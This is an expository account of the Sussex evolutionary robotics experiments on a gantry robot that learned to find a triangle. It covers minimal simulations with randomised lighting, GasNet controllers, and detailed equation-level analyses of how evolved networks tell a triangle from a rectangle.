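The pixel points at the wall when h is between 0 and 22.5 centimetres. Otherwise it points at the floor or over the top of the wall. From 60 centimetres away, a pixel aimed 2 degrees upwards meets the wall at a height of about 21.6 centimetres, close to the top edge, while one aimed 3 degrees upwards passes just over it.

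The pixel's value then followed one of three rules:

- On the triangle or the rectangle, it was between 14 and 15.
- On the dark part of a wall, it was between 0 and 13.
- On the floor or above the walls, it was anywhere from 0 to 15.

The simulation used ranges of brightness for the white paper and the wall instead of modelling lamps, shadows or reflections. Jakobi had observed that these ranges nearly always held in the real arena, even with the lamps flashing, and they were enough to tell the paper from the wall. The program needed only some trigonometry, most of it looked up in tables, whereas the ray tracing of 1992 had to calculate how light travelled around the room.

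But the program still had to choose a particular number within each range, and a controller might have come to depend on how the program chose. If walls had always had the value 7, for instance, a controller could have evolved to work only at that value. Jakobi therefore had the program pick one of three schemes at the start of each trial. In one, every pixel had its own random value, which changed at random intervals averaging two seconds. In another, the values changed only when the robot turned. In the third, all the pixels in a given range shared a single value for the whole trial. A dark wall might flicker in one trial, look patchy in the next and have a uniform value of 12 in the one after. A controller that did well under all three schemes could rely only on the wall being darker than the paper.

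Noise could briefly reverse even that difference. At every step, ten times a second, the program added noise of up to 1.2 units in either direction to each pixel. A wall pixel at 13 could then read higher than a paper pixel at 14, so a controller that reacted to every reading would sometimes have been wrong.

The brightness of the floor and of the space above the walls varied under the same three schemes, but over the full range from 0 to 15. A pixel aimed at either area could be as bright as white paper for one whole trial and as dark as the black wall for the next, so it was useless for finding the triangle.

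### Crooked mirrors and loose belts

The real gantry's mirror was slightly warped and not set at exactly 45 degrees, so objects changed shape and seemed to move upwards in the image as the robot approached them. In each simulated trial, Jakobi tilted the whole view by a random amount between 1 and 8 degrees vertically, always in the same direction, and by up to 3 degrees to either side. He also moved each corner of both shapes sideways by up to 5 centimetres.

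The shifted corners were a severe test. If one corner moved 5 centimetres to the left and the one above it moved 5 centimetres to the right, that side of the rectangle would lean by 10 centimetres from bottom to top, as much as the sides of Jakobi's undistorted triangle. Such extreme cases would have been rare, but a rule that relied on exactly upright edges would have failed often.

The motors were also unreliable. A design fault made the gantry's rollers slide along the rails instead of rolling, with more friction in some places than in others, and the drive belts were so loose that the robot could fail to respond to rapid sequences of commands. Jakobi varied the simulated robot's momentum fourfold between trials and added a random error of up to half a centimetre per second to the wheel speeds, so the robot might veer slightly to one side throughout one trial and to the other in the next.

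He also swapped the two shapes over in half of the trials, so that controllers could not rely on their order.

### Nearly 6,000 generations

Jakobi began with the 1994 methods, including the veto network, the fitness function and the breeding procedure, to allow a direct comparison. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller. He took this to mean that the networks were "just not capable" of the robustness that the simulation required, and switched to another type.

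Each unit in the new networks was either on or off. It added any input from its own pixel to the signals from other units, each multiplied by a weight between −2 and 2, and switched on if the total reached its threshold. The genotype set the weights, thresholds, connections and pixel positions, and could gain or lose whole units. In 1994 every link had the same strength, so evolution now had much more to adjust.

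The best 25 of the 100 genotypes in each generation were the parents of the next. Each controller had eight trials of up to 20 simulated seconds, starting from four positions with the triangle on the left and the same four with it on the right. A trial ended early if the robot hit a wall. The score for a trial was 100 − d, where d was the robot's final distance from the centre of the triangle, and the controller's fitness was the average of its eight scores. There was no separate penalty for finishing beside the rectangle, which lowered the score only because the robot was further from the triangle.

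The controller that Jakobi describes in detail appeared after nearly 6,000 generations, which took about 12 hours on a workstation. With 100 controllers in each generation and eight trials of 20 seconds for each controller, that comes to

6,000 × 100 × 8 × 20 = 96 million seconds,

or more than three years on the real robot. The run tested nearly 600,000 controllers, against roughly a thousand in all three stages of the 1994 work.

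Jakobi's verdict on the veto networks turned out to be wrong. *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error* (Jakobi, Husbands and Smith, 1998) reports that he later evolved them successfully for the same task under the same flashing lamps. This took at least 6,000 generations, about as long as the on-off networks had needed. The paper doesn't say what he did differently, but it warns against the kind of inference he had drawn in 1997. If an evolutionary search fails to find a certain type of solution, that shows only that such solutions are hard to find, not that they don't exist.

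Veto networks that had evolved under steady light failed completely when the lamps came on, but later veto networks that had evolved under varied conditions coped with them. The type of network therefore cannot have been the whole reason for the original failure. The conditions of selection must have mattered a great deal, though the later networks also had far more generations to evolve.

### Two hundred trials under the lamps

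The controller from the 1997 run had 47 units and took input from eight pixels. It first turned the robot clockwise in a tight circle. If the rectangle came into view, the robot turned faster until the rectangle was out of sight again. When the triangle appeared, the robot drove directly to it, correcting its course on the way, which is closed-loop control. The 1994 robot often set off towards the edge of the rectangle and swung away only as it got close, whereas this one turned quickly past it. Jakobi describes this behaviour but does not trace how the controller produced it, so it is unclear how many of the eight pixels it needed.

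Jakobi loaded the network into the real gantry, switched on all the lamps and ran 200 trials, 100 with the triangle on each side. The robot cycled through the same four starting positions as in the simulation. A trial counted as a success if the robot finished in a rectangular zone that extended about 10 centimetres to either side of the triangle and 15 centimetres out from the wall. The computer scored the trials automatically, and Jakobi found that the scores agreed well with those an observer would have given.

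With the triangle on the right, the robot succeeded in 98 trials out of 100. One failure happened when Jakobi's body briefly blocked the light as he polished the gantry's rails to stop the motors from jamming. In the other, the robot drove off into a wall for no obvious reason. Jakobi suggested that the cause was a freak burst of noise or a fault in the machinery or software.

With the triangle on the left, the robot succeeded in 97 out of 100 trials. All three failures began at the starting position furthest from the triangle. Each time, the robot failed to lock on when the triangle first came into view and kept turning, past the rectangle and all the way round. In two of these trials it locked on at the second pass and was moving towards the triangle when time ran out. In the third it missed the triangle again and did not have time for another attempt. Jakobi thought the robot would almost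 certainly have succeeded in all three if the trials had been longer.

The robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials, under lighting in which the earlier controllers had failed completely. This result can't be compared precisely with the older figure of 80 percent, which applied to much easier lighting and came from a conversation or letter, with no record of the number of trials or what counted as success. The 200 trials also tested only one controller, from the four positions at which it had evolved. The gantry stalled or crashed several times during the test, and Jakobi had to restart it from where it had stopped.

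In later work, Husbands and colleagues counted a controller as successful only if it guided the real robot to the triangle in at least 30 successive trials under the flashing lamps. The robot's starting position and heading were random, as were the relative positions of the two shapes on the wall. Controllers with several types of network passed this test, so the 1997 result didn't depend on one good network or four convenient starting points.

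However, nobody reported the most direct comparison, a run of the same length in the same simulation with fixed lighting. Jakobi's controllers evolved through hundreds of times as many tests as the 1994 controllers, and that alone may explain some of the improvement. But longer evolution under steady light would not have favoured controllers that could cope with changing light, so the variation between trials is still by far the most likely explanation for the robot's success under the lamps.

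### Which cues were left

The randomising removed several cues at once. In 1994 a controller could use uneven shading on the walls, and some robots had even chased reflections. In Jakobi's simulation the shading changed in every trial, so controllers could not rely on it. They also could not rely on the triangle being on a particular side, on anything visible above the walls, or on the exact light level. The bolts that had appeared as dark bars in the 1994 camera image were not in the simulation, so no controller could have evolved to steer by them.

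When the lighting was unreliable, the robot could still use the contrast between the white shapes and the dark walls, and where that contrast appeared in the image as it turned. This was enough for the sort of strategy the 1994 controller had used, which required a certain pattern of bright and dark at a few points in the image. Husbands and colleagues report that all the successful controllers they had seen, including the veto networks and the on-off networks, used strategies of this kind. The robots had become much less sensitive to lighting, but they had not acquired anything closer to a general perception of shape.

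Every trial in the simulation showed the same two upright figures, at nearly the same size, in white on a dark wall. A controller therefore gained no advantage from being able to recognise other figures, such as an upside-down triangle, a circle or a triangle in outline. The evolved controller would probably have treated a triangle cut from grey paper as wall if the paper read 10 on the camera's scale, because only walls had that brightness in the simulation.

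Jakobi made a stronger claim for his method, arguing that controllers evolved in a minimal simulation have to perform the "real" task in a general way, without relying on accidental features of the place where they evolved. He cited a much-repeated story, possibly untrue, about an American military neural network trained to recognise photographs of tanks. All the pictures with tanks had been taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell the time of day instead. He wrote that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation.

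That is right only if the builder realises that the time of day has to vary independently of the tanks. Jakobi called identifying the features to randomise the most difficult part of making them unreliable, since they can be hard to spot. The Sussex researchers knew that lighting was one of them because they had already watched their robots fail at night.

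## Did other evolutionary runs find the same tricks?

By 1998 the Sussex group had evolved more than 100 new controllers that reliably reached the triangle. All of them told the two shapes apart in one or both of two closely related ways. One was to compare the brightness of two points in the image, much as the 1994 controller had. The other was to respond to the order in which two points brightened as the robot turned.

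The 1994 controller came from a single run on the real gantry, which cannot show whether its result is typical. Minimal simulations made runs fast enough to repeat many times. Most of the new controllers were also a new type of network, which the group had developed for reasons unrelated to triangles.

### Networks with gas

Husbands introduced the GasNet in *Evolving Robot Behaviours with Diffusing GasNetworks*. It is a network in which some units also emit a simulated gas that changes how nearby units respond. The gas was inspired by nitric oxide, which some nerve cells release. Most signalling chemicals in the brain act only at the junction between two cells, but nitric oxide molecules are small enough to pass through cell membranes, so the gas spreads in all directions and can affect cells that have no direct connection to its source. The group warned that its biological vocabulary was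 an analogy.

In the version that the group used most, the output of unit i at time step n is

O_i(n) = tanh[k_i(n) × (S_i(n) + I_i(n)) + b_i].

Here S is the sum of the signals from other units. Each signal is the sender's output from the previous step, multiplied by +1 if the link is excitatory and by −1 if it is inhibitory. I is the unit's visual input, if it has one, and b is a constant set by the genotype. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

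The remaining term, k, determines how steeply the output responds to the input. Suppose b is zero and the inputs add up to 0.5. If k is 0.25, the output is about 0.12. If k is 4, the output is about 0.96, and if k is −4, it is about −0.96. Each unit's k stays the same throughout a trial unless there is gas, which can change it while the robot is moving.

For this purpose, every unit has a position on an imaginary flat surface. The genotype determines whether a unit emits gas, which of two gases it emits, and what triggers it. The trigger can be the unit's own output rising above 0.5 or enough of either gas arriving from elsewhere. The gas builds up over 1 to 11 time steps, depending on the genotype, and fades at the same rate once emission stops.

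The concentration also falls with distance. If a unit's gas reaches as far as r, its concentration at a distance d is e^(−2d/r) times the concentration at the source. That is about 37 percent at half of r, and the concentration is zero beyond r. Gas 1 moves the k of any unit it reaches up a list of eleven values between −4 and 4, and gas 2 moves it down. Higher concentrations move k further. A unit may therefore respond strongly to a visual input at one moment and hardly at all a few steps later, even though its links haven't changed.

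### Forty runs

Husbands reported that his first GasNets evolved to solve the triangle task in fewer than 800 generations, whereas Jakobi's on-off networks took about 6,000. But the two projects differed in other ways, including how the genotype specified the links. Husbands and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison by evolving the same networks with the gas switched on in some runs and off in others.

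They did this under two wiring schemes. In the first, the genotype gives each unit two wedge-shaped areas of the surface, and the unit sends excitatory links to every unit in one wedge and inhibitory links to every unit in the other. In the second, the genotype specifies four points for each unit, and the unit sends a link to the unit nearest each point, if that unit is close enough. The researchers did ten runs for each combination of wiring and gas.

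| Wiring | Gas | Median generations to reliable success | Fastest and slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedges | on | 1,050 | 300 and 3,100 |
| Wedges | off | 3,000 | 1,000 and 7,000 |
| Points | on | 825 | 200 and 2,300 |
| Points | off | 4,000 | 900 and more than 10,000 |

Four of the ten runs with points and no gas had not produced a reliable controller when the researchers stopped them at 10,000 generations. Under both schemes, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gas clearly helped, but it cannot explain all of the improvement over the older networks, because the median run without gas also took well under 6,000 generations.

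In *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, Smith, Husbands and colleagues later found the same advantage over a range of mutation rates. They looked for a simple explanation, such as there being more good controllers among all possible GasNets, but massive random sampling found very few good controllers of either kind. They concluded that GasNets had the advantage because mutations can adjust how quickly the gas builds up and fades, which makes it easier to fit the network's timing to the robot's surroundings.

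Smith, Husbands and O'Shea tested this idea in *Temporally adaptive networks* by changing the conditions for finished controllers and letting evolution continue. Controllers with gas readapted faster. The researchers also examined two controllers, one with gas and one without, that used the same strategy to tell the shapes apart. The gas therefore made a working controller easier to find, but the strategy did not depend on it.

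### Two ways to find a triangle

In the first of the two strategies Husbands and colleagues describe, the robot moves until one visual input is bright and another is darker. The inputs are placed in the image so that this happens reliably only when the robot is facing the triangle. The second strategy needs two inputs, one above the other. As the robot turns towards a triangle, the lower input brightens clearly before the upper one, whereas with a rectangle they brighten at almost the same time.

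The first strategy needs only the current readings, but the second also needs information about the recent past, because once both inputs are bright, their readings no longer show which brightened first. A loop in the network can preserve this information, as can gas that lingers for a few steps.

An example illustrates how large the difference in timing might be. It uses the dimensions of the arena that Jakobi simulated, but the positions of the two visual inputs are invented. The triangle is 20 centimetres wide at the base and 22.5 centimetres high, and the robot is 80 centimetres directly in front of it. The two inputs are aimed at points on the wall 5 and 17 centimetres above the floor.

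At height h, the distance from the triangle's centre line to its edge is

x(h) = 10 × (1 − h / 22.5) centimetres.

This gives about 7.8 centimetres at the lower height and 2.4 at the upper one. The edge is therefore about 5.3 centimetres further in for the upper input, or about 3.8 degrees seen from 80 centimetres. After the lower input reaches the white paper, the robot has to turn by that angle before the upper input reaches it. The sides of a rectangle are vertical, so both inputs brighten at the same time.

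Whether a network can use a gap of 3.8 degrees depends on how fast the robot turns. At 20 degrees a second the gap lasts about 0.19 seconds, or two updates of a network that runs ten times a second. At 40 degrees a second it lasts only one update. The real robot's mirror was another limit. In 1994 it turned in steps of 3.75 degrees, and if it still did so, the gap was about one step wide. Husbands and colleagues stress that every successful controller combined the layout of its inputs with a suitable way of moving, and this example shows why neither would have worked alone.

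The gap also stays the same as the robot gets closer. Each visual input points in a fixed direction from the mirror, which is 19.5 centimetres above the floor. From 40 centimetres away, the same two inputs meet the wall at heights of about 12.3 and 18.3 centimetres, where the triangle's edges are 2.7 centimetres apart. The robot is half as far away, so this smaller distance again spans about 3.8 degrees. A controller that turned at a steady speed could therefore use the same delay at any distance, as long as both inputs still crossed the triangle. The gap would shrink if the robot approached from the side, because the triangle would look narrower.

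The shifted corners made the rectangle's sides lean in the simulation, so its gap would rarely have been exactly zero. A controller that treated any delay as the sign of a triangle would often have gone to the wrong shape. A reliable controller had to ignore short delays and respond to longer ones.

The example also shows why the two strategies are similar. During the gap, the lower input is bright and the upper one is dark, which is the kind of combination the first strategy requires. Both strategies depend on the slope of the triangle's sides.

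### Which strategy did the 1994 controller use?

Some later papers say that the 1994 robot recognised the triangle by the order in which its two receptive fields became active, which is the second strategy. But in the original analysis, Harvey and colleagues described a response to each combination of brightness levels and did not say that the order mattered.

The mistake is easy to make, because the two fields of a turning robot do brighten one after the other, and either strategy can make the robot turn and then drive towards the triangle. The robot's behaviour near the rectangle is better evidence of which strategy it used. The 1994 robot often set off towards the rectangle's edge and turned away only when it got close, which is what a rule based on present brightness would produce. A controller that used the order of brightening would normally have turned past the rectangle without setting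 off towards it.

The Sussex researchers' papers sometimes differ on which controller used which strategy. Jakobi and colleagues list a GasNet with two visual inputs as an example of the first strategy. Husbands and colleagues traced what appears to be the same network unit by unit and found that its behaviour depended on which of two inputs, one above the other, brightened first. After that, it drove the robot without using vision.

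This disagreement doesn't affect the claim that there were only two strategies, because the network uses one of them either way. But it does show that sorting the controllers took judgement. The group published detailed analyses of only a few controllers, so readers have to trust that it did not mistake a third strategy for one of the first two.

### How much does the agreement prove?

The 100-plus controllers may not all be independent discoveries, because controllers from the same run are close relatives and are likely to share a strategy. The forty runs in the comparison produced 36 successes, so the other controllers must have come from these runs or from others. Husbands and colleagues do not say how many runs there were in total.

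The earlier counts are also imprecise. Husbands, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Brains, Gases and Robots*, refer to more than 50 successful GasNets, but Jakobi and colleagues give the same figure for all network types combined. They had 5 to 15 runs for most types and did not yet claim to have "enough data to make strong and rigorous statements".

The runs also shared the same robot and the same pair of shapes, and all but the 1994 work took place in simulation. In that simulation, brightness was useful only for telling white paper from dark wall. The triangle and the rectangle had the same height and the same width at the base. The only dependable difference between them was that the triangle narrowed towards the top, so any successful controller had to use that somehow.

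Other ways of telling the triangle from the rectangle were possible in principle. A network could have timed how long one input stayed bright as the robot turned and compared this with the time for an input higher up. It could also have added up the readings of many pixels to estimate the area of white paper, since the triangle has half the area of the rectangle. The group saw neither strategy. Jakobi and colleagues describe repeated evolution as a way of sampling the solutions that are easy to find. On that reading, comparing two points was much easier to find than either alternative.

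The 1994 controller strengthens the case because it used a version of the first strategy, even though it evolved in real light and from a population that could already approach white targets.

The networks differed much more in their internal structure than in their strategies. Jakobi and colleagues found that the on-off networks had the most complicated wiring and the GasNets the simplest, with the veto networks in between. When Husbands evolved GasNets to steer a small robot through a T-shaped maze, he found many different mechanisms among the successful controllers. This suggests that the triangle task limited the number of strategies, although a mechanism inside a network is not the same as a strategy of movement.

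### Why use so few of the 1,250 pixels?

The camera image in these experiments contained about 1,250 pixels, and the genotype could connect the network to any number of them. Husbands and colleagues show two typical GasNets, one with two visual inputs and the other with three. The fitness function scored only how far the robot had moved towards the triangle, with extra weight on the worst trials, so it did not penalise controllers for using more inputs.

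This is partly because the task did not require more, as the 1994 controller had already shown. Many of the pixels were also useless, because from 80 centimetres away only about half would have been aimed at a wall, and the simulation randomised the brightness of everything above the walls and on the floor. But about 600 pixels could still have helped.

The starting conditions also mattered. Husbands and colleagues began with "fairly small networks" of 13 to 15 units. Four of those units drove the wheels and could not receive visual input. Each of the others had a genetic switch that could connect it to a pixel, and in a random genotype this switch would be on about half the time. A typical founder therefore had only about five visual inputs.

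Evolution could add more units, but only slowly. About 1 percent of offspring gained a unit and 0.8 percent lost one. If selection had made no difference, a line of descent lasting 1,000 generations would have gained roughly ten units and lost eight. Most of the runs with gas ended after about 1,000 generations or slightly more, so they had no realistic chance of producing networks with hundreds of visual inputs. The later experiments by Smith and colleagues started with even smaller networks, of ten units.

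These starting conditions explain why the networks didn't become large, but not why some of them shrank. The GasNet with two visual inputs had only eight units, one of which did nothing, even though additions were slightly more common than deletions. The high mutation rate may be the reason. About 4 percent of the numbers in a genotype changed each time it was copied, which Smith and colleagues describe as much more than usual in artificial evolution. With 19 numbers per unit, a 14-unit network would undergo about ten changes in every copy. A controller that depended on two pixels and a few units had fewer parts for these changes to damage, so more of its offspring would have worked.

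Husbands and colleagues attributed the small number of inputs to the encoding, the network's dynamics, the robot, the camera and the task, which they thought had together created "'easy' routes to simple controllers employing very low bandwidth vision".

Other experiments help a little to separate the effects of the task from those of the evolutionary setup. The number of inputs varied with the type of network and the way it evolved, from two in the 1994 controller to eight in Jakobi's 1997 controller, but the comparison between two points kept recurring. That comparison is probably a response to the task. The very low numbers of inputs are at least partly due to the small networks that evolution started with.

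Many controllers also had a few visual inputs besides the main pair, so not all of these robots saw with only two pixels. The Sussex papers say that these extra inputs and the networks' internal dynamics helped the robots cope with the flashing lamps, but they do not explain what the extra inputs did. One might have helped distinguish the paper target from a brightly lit stretch of wall, or kept the robot on course once it was moving.

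The group does not report a run that began with networks of a hundred or more visual inputs, which would have been a good test. If the successful controllers had lost most of those inputs, or had stopped using them, then starting with few inputs could not explain the small numbers.

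## How can a robot reach the triangle after it has stopped looking?

In one of the evolved GasNets, camera input determined only when the robot set off. The robot turned anticlockwise until its view had swept across the triangle. The network then switched permanently into a different state, and the robot drove forward in a wide clockwise curve that ended at the triangle. After the switch, the camera image could not affect the wheels. Husbands and colleagues call this open-loop control "ballistic".

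The controller is unusual because most of the successful GasNets were closed-loop and used the camera to steer all the way to the triangle. Like the others, it passed the test of thirty successful trials in a row on the real robot. It had only eight units and two visual inputs, so the group could write an equation for every unit and explain the whole network.

### Two wheels and four motor units

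As in the earlier networks, each wheel has a forward unit and a backward unit. In a GasNet, a motor unit is on if its output is above zero and off otherwise, so a wheel stands still if both of its units are on.

In this network the two forward units settle at constant outputs of about 0.31 and 0.16, so they are always on. Steering therefore depends only on the two backward units, unit 3 for the left wheel and unit 2 for the right. During the search, unit 3 is on and the left wheel stands still. Unit 2 is on for only one time step in eight, so the right wheel runs most of the time and the robot pivots anticlockwise around its left wheel.

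The switch turns unit 3 off. The left wheel now runs all the time, while the right wheel still misses one step in eight, so the robot moves forward and veers slightly to the right. If the robot has no momentum, it turns one seventh as fast as it did during the search, and its path is a circle with a radius of 7.5 times the distance between the wheels. With wheels 15 centimetres apart, the width of the robot's body, the radius would be about 112 centimetres.

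Unit 3 belongs to a small group with units 6 and 7, which receive the two visual inputs. Unit 2 is paired with unit 5, and neither has any visual input. The two groups are not connected, and unit 4 does nothing. Smith and colleagues found that both groups failed when they switched off the gas.

### The switch

Unit 6 reads an upper pixel and unit 7 reads one directly below it. Both ignore any brightness under 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 12.6 on the camera's scale of 0 to 15. In the simulation, white paper normally exceeded this threshold, and nearly all wall readings fell below it.

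Without gas, the output of unit 7 at each time step depends on its previous output, y, and its visual input, I:

next y = tanh[2 × (y + I) − 0.32].

When the pixel is dark, I is zero and the equation has three fixed points, which are outputs that reproduce themselves from one step to the next. They are about −1.0, 0.3 and 0.9. A fixed point is stable if the unit returns to it after a small disturbance. At each step the disturbance is multiplied by the slope of the equation at that point, which for these units has the size

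|K × (1 − a²)|,

where K is the gain, the number that determines how steeply a unit responds, and a is the output at the fixed point. The point is stable if the result is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

For unit 7, the slope is below 0.1 at an output of −1.0, about 0.4 at 0.9 and about 1.8 at 0.3. Smith and colleagues describe all three points as stable, but by their own test the point at 0.3 is not. In the dark, an output below 0.3 falls to −1.0 and an output above it rises to 0.9.

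The unit's output starts low and stays low until its pixel brightens. Full brightness pushes the output to nearly 1. If the pixel goes dark again, the output falls only to 0.9, so the unit keeps a permanent record that the pixel was lit. Its output also inhibits unit 3, which lets the left wheel run.

Any white object would activate unit 7 if it worked alone. Unit 6 prevents this when the upper pixel brightens first, by emitting a gas that reaches unit 7 by the next time step and changes its gain from 2 to −0.25. With a negative gain, light lowers the output instead of raising it, and unit 7 settles at about −0.43 even when its pixel is fully bright. Unit 3 stays on, so the robot keeps turning.

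The same thing happens if both pixels brighten together, as they do when the robot sweeps across the rectangle. Unit 7 briefly inhibits unit 3, which slightly slows the turn, but the gas from unit 6 quickly stops it. Unit 6 has only one fixed point in the dark, at about −0.8, so it retains no record of the rectangle once the robot has passed.

When the robot sweeps across the triangle, the lower pixel brightens first. Unit 7 emits the same kind of gas as unit 6, but its gas takes longer to build up. If unit 7 has a lead of at least four time steps (about 0.4 seconds), its gas reduces unit 6's gain so much that even full brightness cannot raise unit 6's output to 0.5, the level at which it would emit gas. Unit 7 therefore stays on and keeps emitting gas, which keeps unit 6 disabled.

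### One pulse in eight steps

The right backward unit produces its regular pulse without any clock or counter. Its equation is

next y = tanh[−K × (y + 0.44) − 0.66].

The 0.44 is the constant output of unit 5, which receives no signals from other units. (Smith and colleagues print one version of this equation with a wrong sign, but the fixed points they report are those of the version here.) The gain K is normally 4. The equation then has a single fixed point near −0.48, where the size of the slope is

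4 × (1 − 0.48²) ≈ 3.1.

This point is unstable because a small disturbance roughly triples at each step. The disturbance also changes sign each time because the slope is negative, so the output soon alternates between nearly −1 and nearly +1.

If nothing interrupted that swing, the right wheel would stop on every other step. After the switch, the robot would then drive in a tight circle with a radius of about 22 centimetres, one and a half times the distance between its wheels.

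The gas interrupts the swing. When unit 2's output rises above 0.5, it emits gas 1. Unit 5 responds by emitting gas 2, which lowers the gain of unit 2 from 4 to 0.25. The fixed point moves to about −0.55, where the slope is

0.25 × (1 − 0.55²) ≈ 0.17.

This point is stable because a disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. But the gas lasts only one step before the gain returns to 4.

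Husbands and colleagues report that after the damped step there are five more steps before the cycle begins again. The equation gives the same timing if the gain drops two steps after each pulse and unit 5's output is taken as 0.446 instead of the rounded 0.44:

| Steps after the pulse | Gain | Output of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.479 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.485 |
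| 4 | 4 | −0.467 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.521 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.344 |
| 7 | 4 | −0.789 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.61 |

The single step at low gain leaves the output within about 0.0015 of the unstable fixed point at −0.480. The distance then roughly triples at each step, and the output takes six steps to rise above zero. If the low-gain step had left the output about nine times further away on the same side, the pulse would have come two steps sooner. Evolution could therefore change the rhythm by slightly adjusting the units' settings or the gas. The flashing lamps cannot disturb the rhythm because neither unit has a visual input.

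Husbands, Philippides and colleagues report in *The Shifting Network* that gas-based oscillators like this one evolved independently in several runs. They suggest that such oscillators are building blocks that evolution finds easily.

### Why the robot needs the curve

By the time the robot starts to drive forward, it has turned too far and is facing left of the triangle. The switch from turning to driving forward takes several time steps, and the robot's simulated momentum carries the turn on a little longer. If the robot drove straight ahead, it would hit the wall beyond the triangle, so it has to veer right.

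Smith and colleagues describe the one-in-eight rhythm as "perfectly tuned" to the robot's speed and wheels, the triangle and the arena. They do not report trying other rhythms. By a rough calculation, a robot curving along a circle with a radius of 112 centimetres would reach a triangle 80 centimetres away if it set off facing about 21 degrees too far to the left. From 40 centimetres away, it would need to be off by only about 10 degrees, so the same curve can't exactly correct the same error at every distance.

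The robot's aim doesn't have to be exact, because the fitness function gave full marks to a robot that came within 10 centimetres of the triangle at any time during the trial. A robot that set off from 40 centimetres away with an error of 21 degrees would still pass about 7 centimetres from it. The robot also did not need to slow down or stop. Husbands and colleagues later described success more strictly, as reaching the triangle and staying there. Nothing in this network stops the wheels on arrival, so if the robot did stay, the wall presumably blocked it.

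The gantry's slipping rollers and loose belts must have pushed the robot slightly off its curve, and after the switch it could not correct the error. It still succeeded thirty times in a row, so the drive was probably short enough for these errors to stay small.

### What would fool it

Smith and colleagues predicted from the equations how the controller would fail. They do not report testing this with other shapes or misleading lights, but the mechanism supports the predictions well.

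A flash of light that reached only the lower pixel could trigger the switch. Smith and colleagues say that the lower pixel must be bright for four time steps while the upper one stays dark, which would give the controller some protection. But a flash of two steps might be enough if the upper pixel stayed dark while the gas built up. By the equation for unit 7, two steps of full brightness raise the unit's output above the dividing line at 0.3, and after that it rises without further light. A false trigger would ruin the whole trial, because the network cannot return to searching.

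The robot would also approach other bright shapes with a suitably sloping edge, but it would ignore a triangle whose edge was too steep to give the lower pixel its four-step lead. Smith and colleagues list upside-down and right-angled triangles among those it would miss.

Whether the robot sets off towards a right-angled triangle probably depends on which side the vertical edge is on. A robot turning anticlockwise sweeps its view from right to left, so it meets the right-hand edge of each shape first. If that edge is vertical, both pixels brighten together and the robot keeps turning. If the vertical edge is on the left, the robot meets the sloping side first and should set off as it does for the original triangle. The left-hand side of a shape should make no difference, since the network has already switched by the time the robot sees it.

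Nobody in the group reports moving the triangle after the switch, but the equations leave little doubt that the robot would still follow the same curve to where the triangle had been. Unit 7 stays on without light, and unit 6 can't turn it off. Removing the triangle, covering the lens or turning off the lamps would therefore make no difference. If somebody turned the robot by hand, it would follow the same curve but start in the wrong direction. By contrast, the narrow-target controller of 1994 could follow a moving cylinder because it kept using its visual inputs.

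### Changing the robot's speed

A rule based on which pixel brightens first, and by how many time steps, works only if the robot turns at a suitable speed. Smith and colleagues tested how much their controllers depended on speed by running the motors at double or a quarter of their usual speed. They did not report separate results for the open-loop controller. They began with two other controllers, one with gas and one without, that shared a strategy.

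Both controllers timed how long the upper part of the view stayed bright as the robot turned. A triangle is narrow at the top, so it produces a shorter bright period than a rectangle. Another visual input passed over the shape slightly later and made the robot drive forward if it detected something bright, unless the bright period had been too long. This is a third way to tell the shapes apart, so the group's 1998 finding that every successful controller used one or both of two strategies does not hold for all its later controllers.

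In the controller with gas, two units emitted gas while their pixels were bright. The gas took time to fade, so its concentration roughly reflected how long the bright period had lasted. Enough gas raised the gain of a third unit, which had its own visual input, and that unit then switched off the right wheel's forward unit. The robot kept turning and passed the rectangle. The genotype directly specifies how fast each unit's gas builds up and fades, so evolution can adjust this timing by changing one number.

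The controller without gas used three units, each connected to all the others. In bright light their outputs drifted towards one stable state over about ten time steps, and in the dark they drifted back over about thirty. The drift depended on all the connections and settings together, so no single one determined its speed.

At the new speeds, the two controllers scored only 0.15 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Smith and colleagues then evolved each controller again until it was perfect at the new speed, changing only the parts of the genotype that specified the timer. They did this twenty times for each controller at each speed. They repeated the test with twenty controllers of each type, chosen at random from those already perfect at the usual speed, with ten runs for each controller.

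| Controllers | Speed | Gas | Average score before re-evolving | Mean generations | Median generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | double | yes | 0.17 | 10 | 10 |
| Matched pair | double | no | 0.15 | 409 | 360 |
| Matched pair | quarter | yes | 0.36 | 30 | 19 |
| Matched pair | quarter | no | 0.21 | 591 | 608 |
| Twenty of each type | double | yes | 0.27 | 107 | 36 |
| Twenty of each type | double | no | 0.26 | 240 | 49 |
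| Twenty of each type | quarter | yes | 0.35 | 108 | 13 |
| Twenty of each type | quarter | no | 0.29 | 116 | 21 |

Gas had a huge advantage in the matched pair, but that comparison used only two networks and a timer that gas makes unusually easy to build. Smith and colleagues recognised this problem, so they tested the larger sample. There the advantage was much smaller, and at quarter speed the two means were almost the same. They still found a significant difference between the medians. But each controller supplied ten of the 200 runs for its type, and if the statistical test treated those runs as independent, it overstated the strength of the evidence.

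A separate experiment avoids some of these problems because it doesn't involve a robot. Smith and colleagues evolved networks of four units to produce repeating patterns, such as ten ones followed by four zeros. They did fifty evolutionary runs for each of four patterns, with and without gas. For the ten-and-four pattern, the networks with gas needed an average of 18,000 evaluations, compared with 36,000 for those without. Networks with gas also needed about half as many evaluations for the other patterns, even though their genotypes had 42 numbers to evolve rather than 18.

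These experiments support the claim that gas makes it easier for evolution to adjust a network's timing, though for the robot task the size of the advantage depends heavily on the controllers chosen. They also show that controllers both with and without gas depended on the robot's speed. Controllers that were perfect at the usual speed scored about a quarter to a third of full marks at the new speeds, although the shapes, lighting rules and networks were unchanged.

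## Which tricks showed in behaviour, and which only under analysis?

A trick here is any way of scoring well that the researchers had not planned. The Sussex group's results suggest that some tricks could have been exposed only by analysing the evolved controller, and show that others could have been exposed without analysis. Smith and colleagues worked out from a network's equations that its robot would miss an upside-down triangle, but they could also have found this by turning the triangle upside down and watching the robot. Harvey and colleagues likewise relied on analysis to explain the 1994 shape controller.

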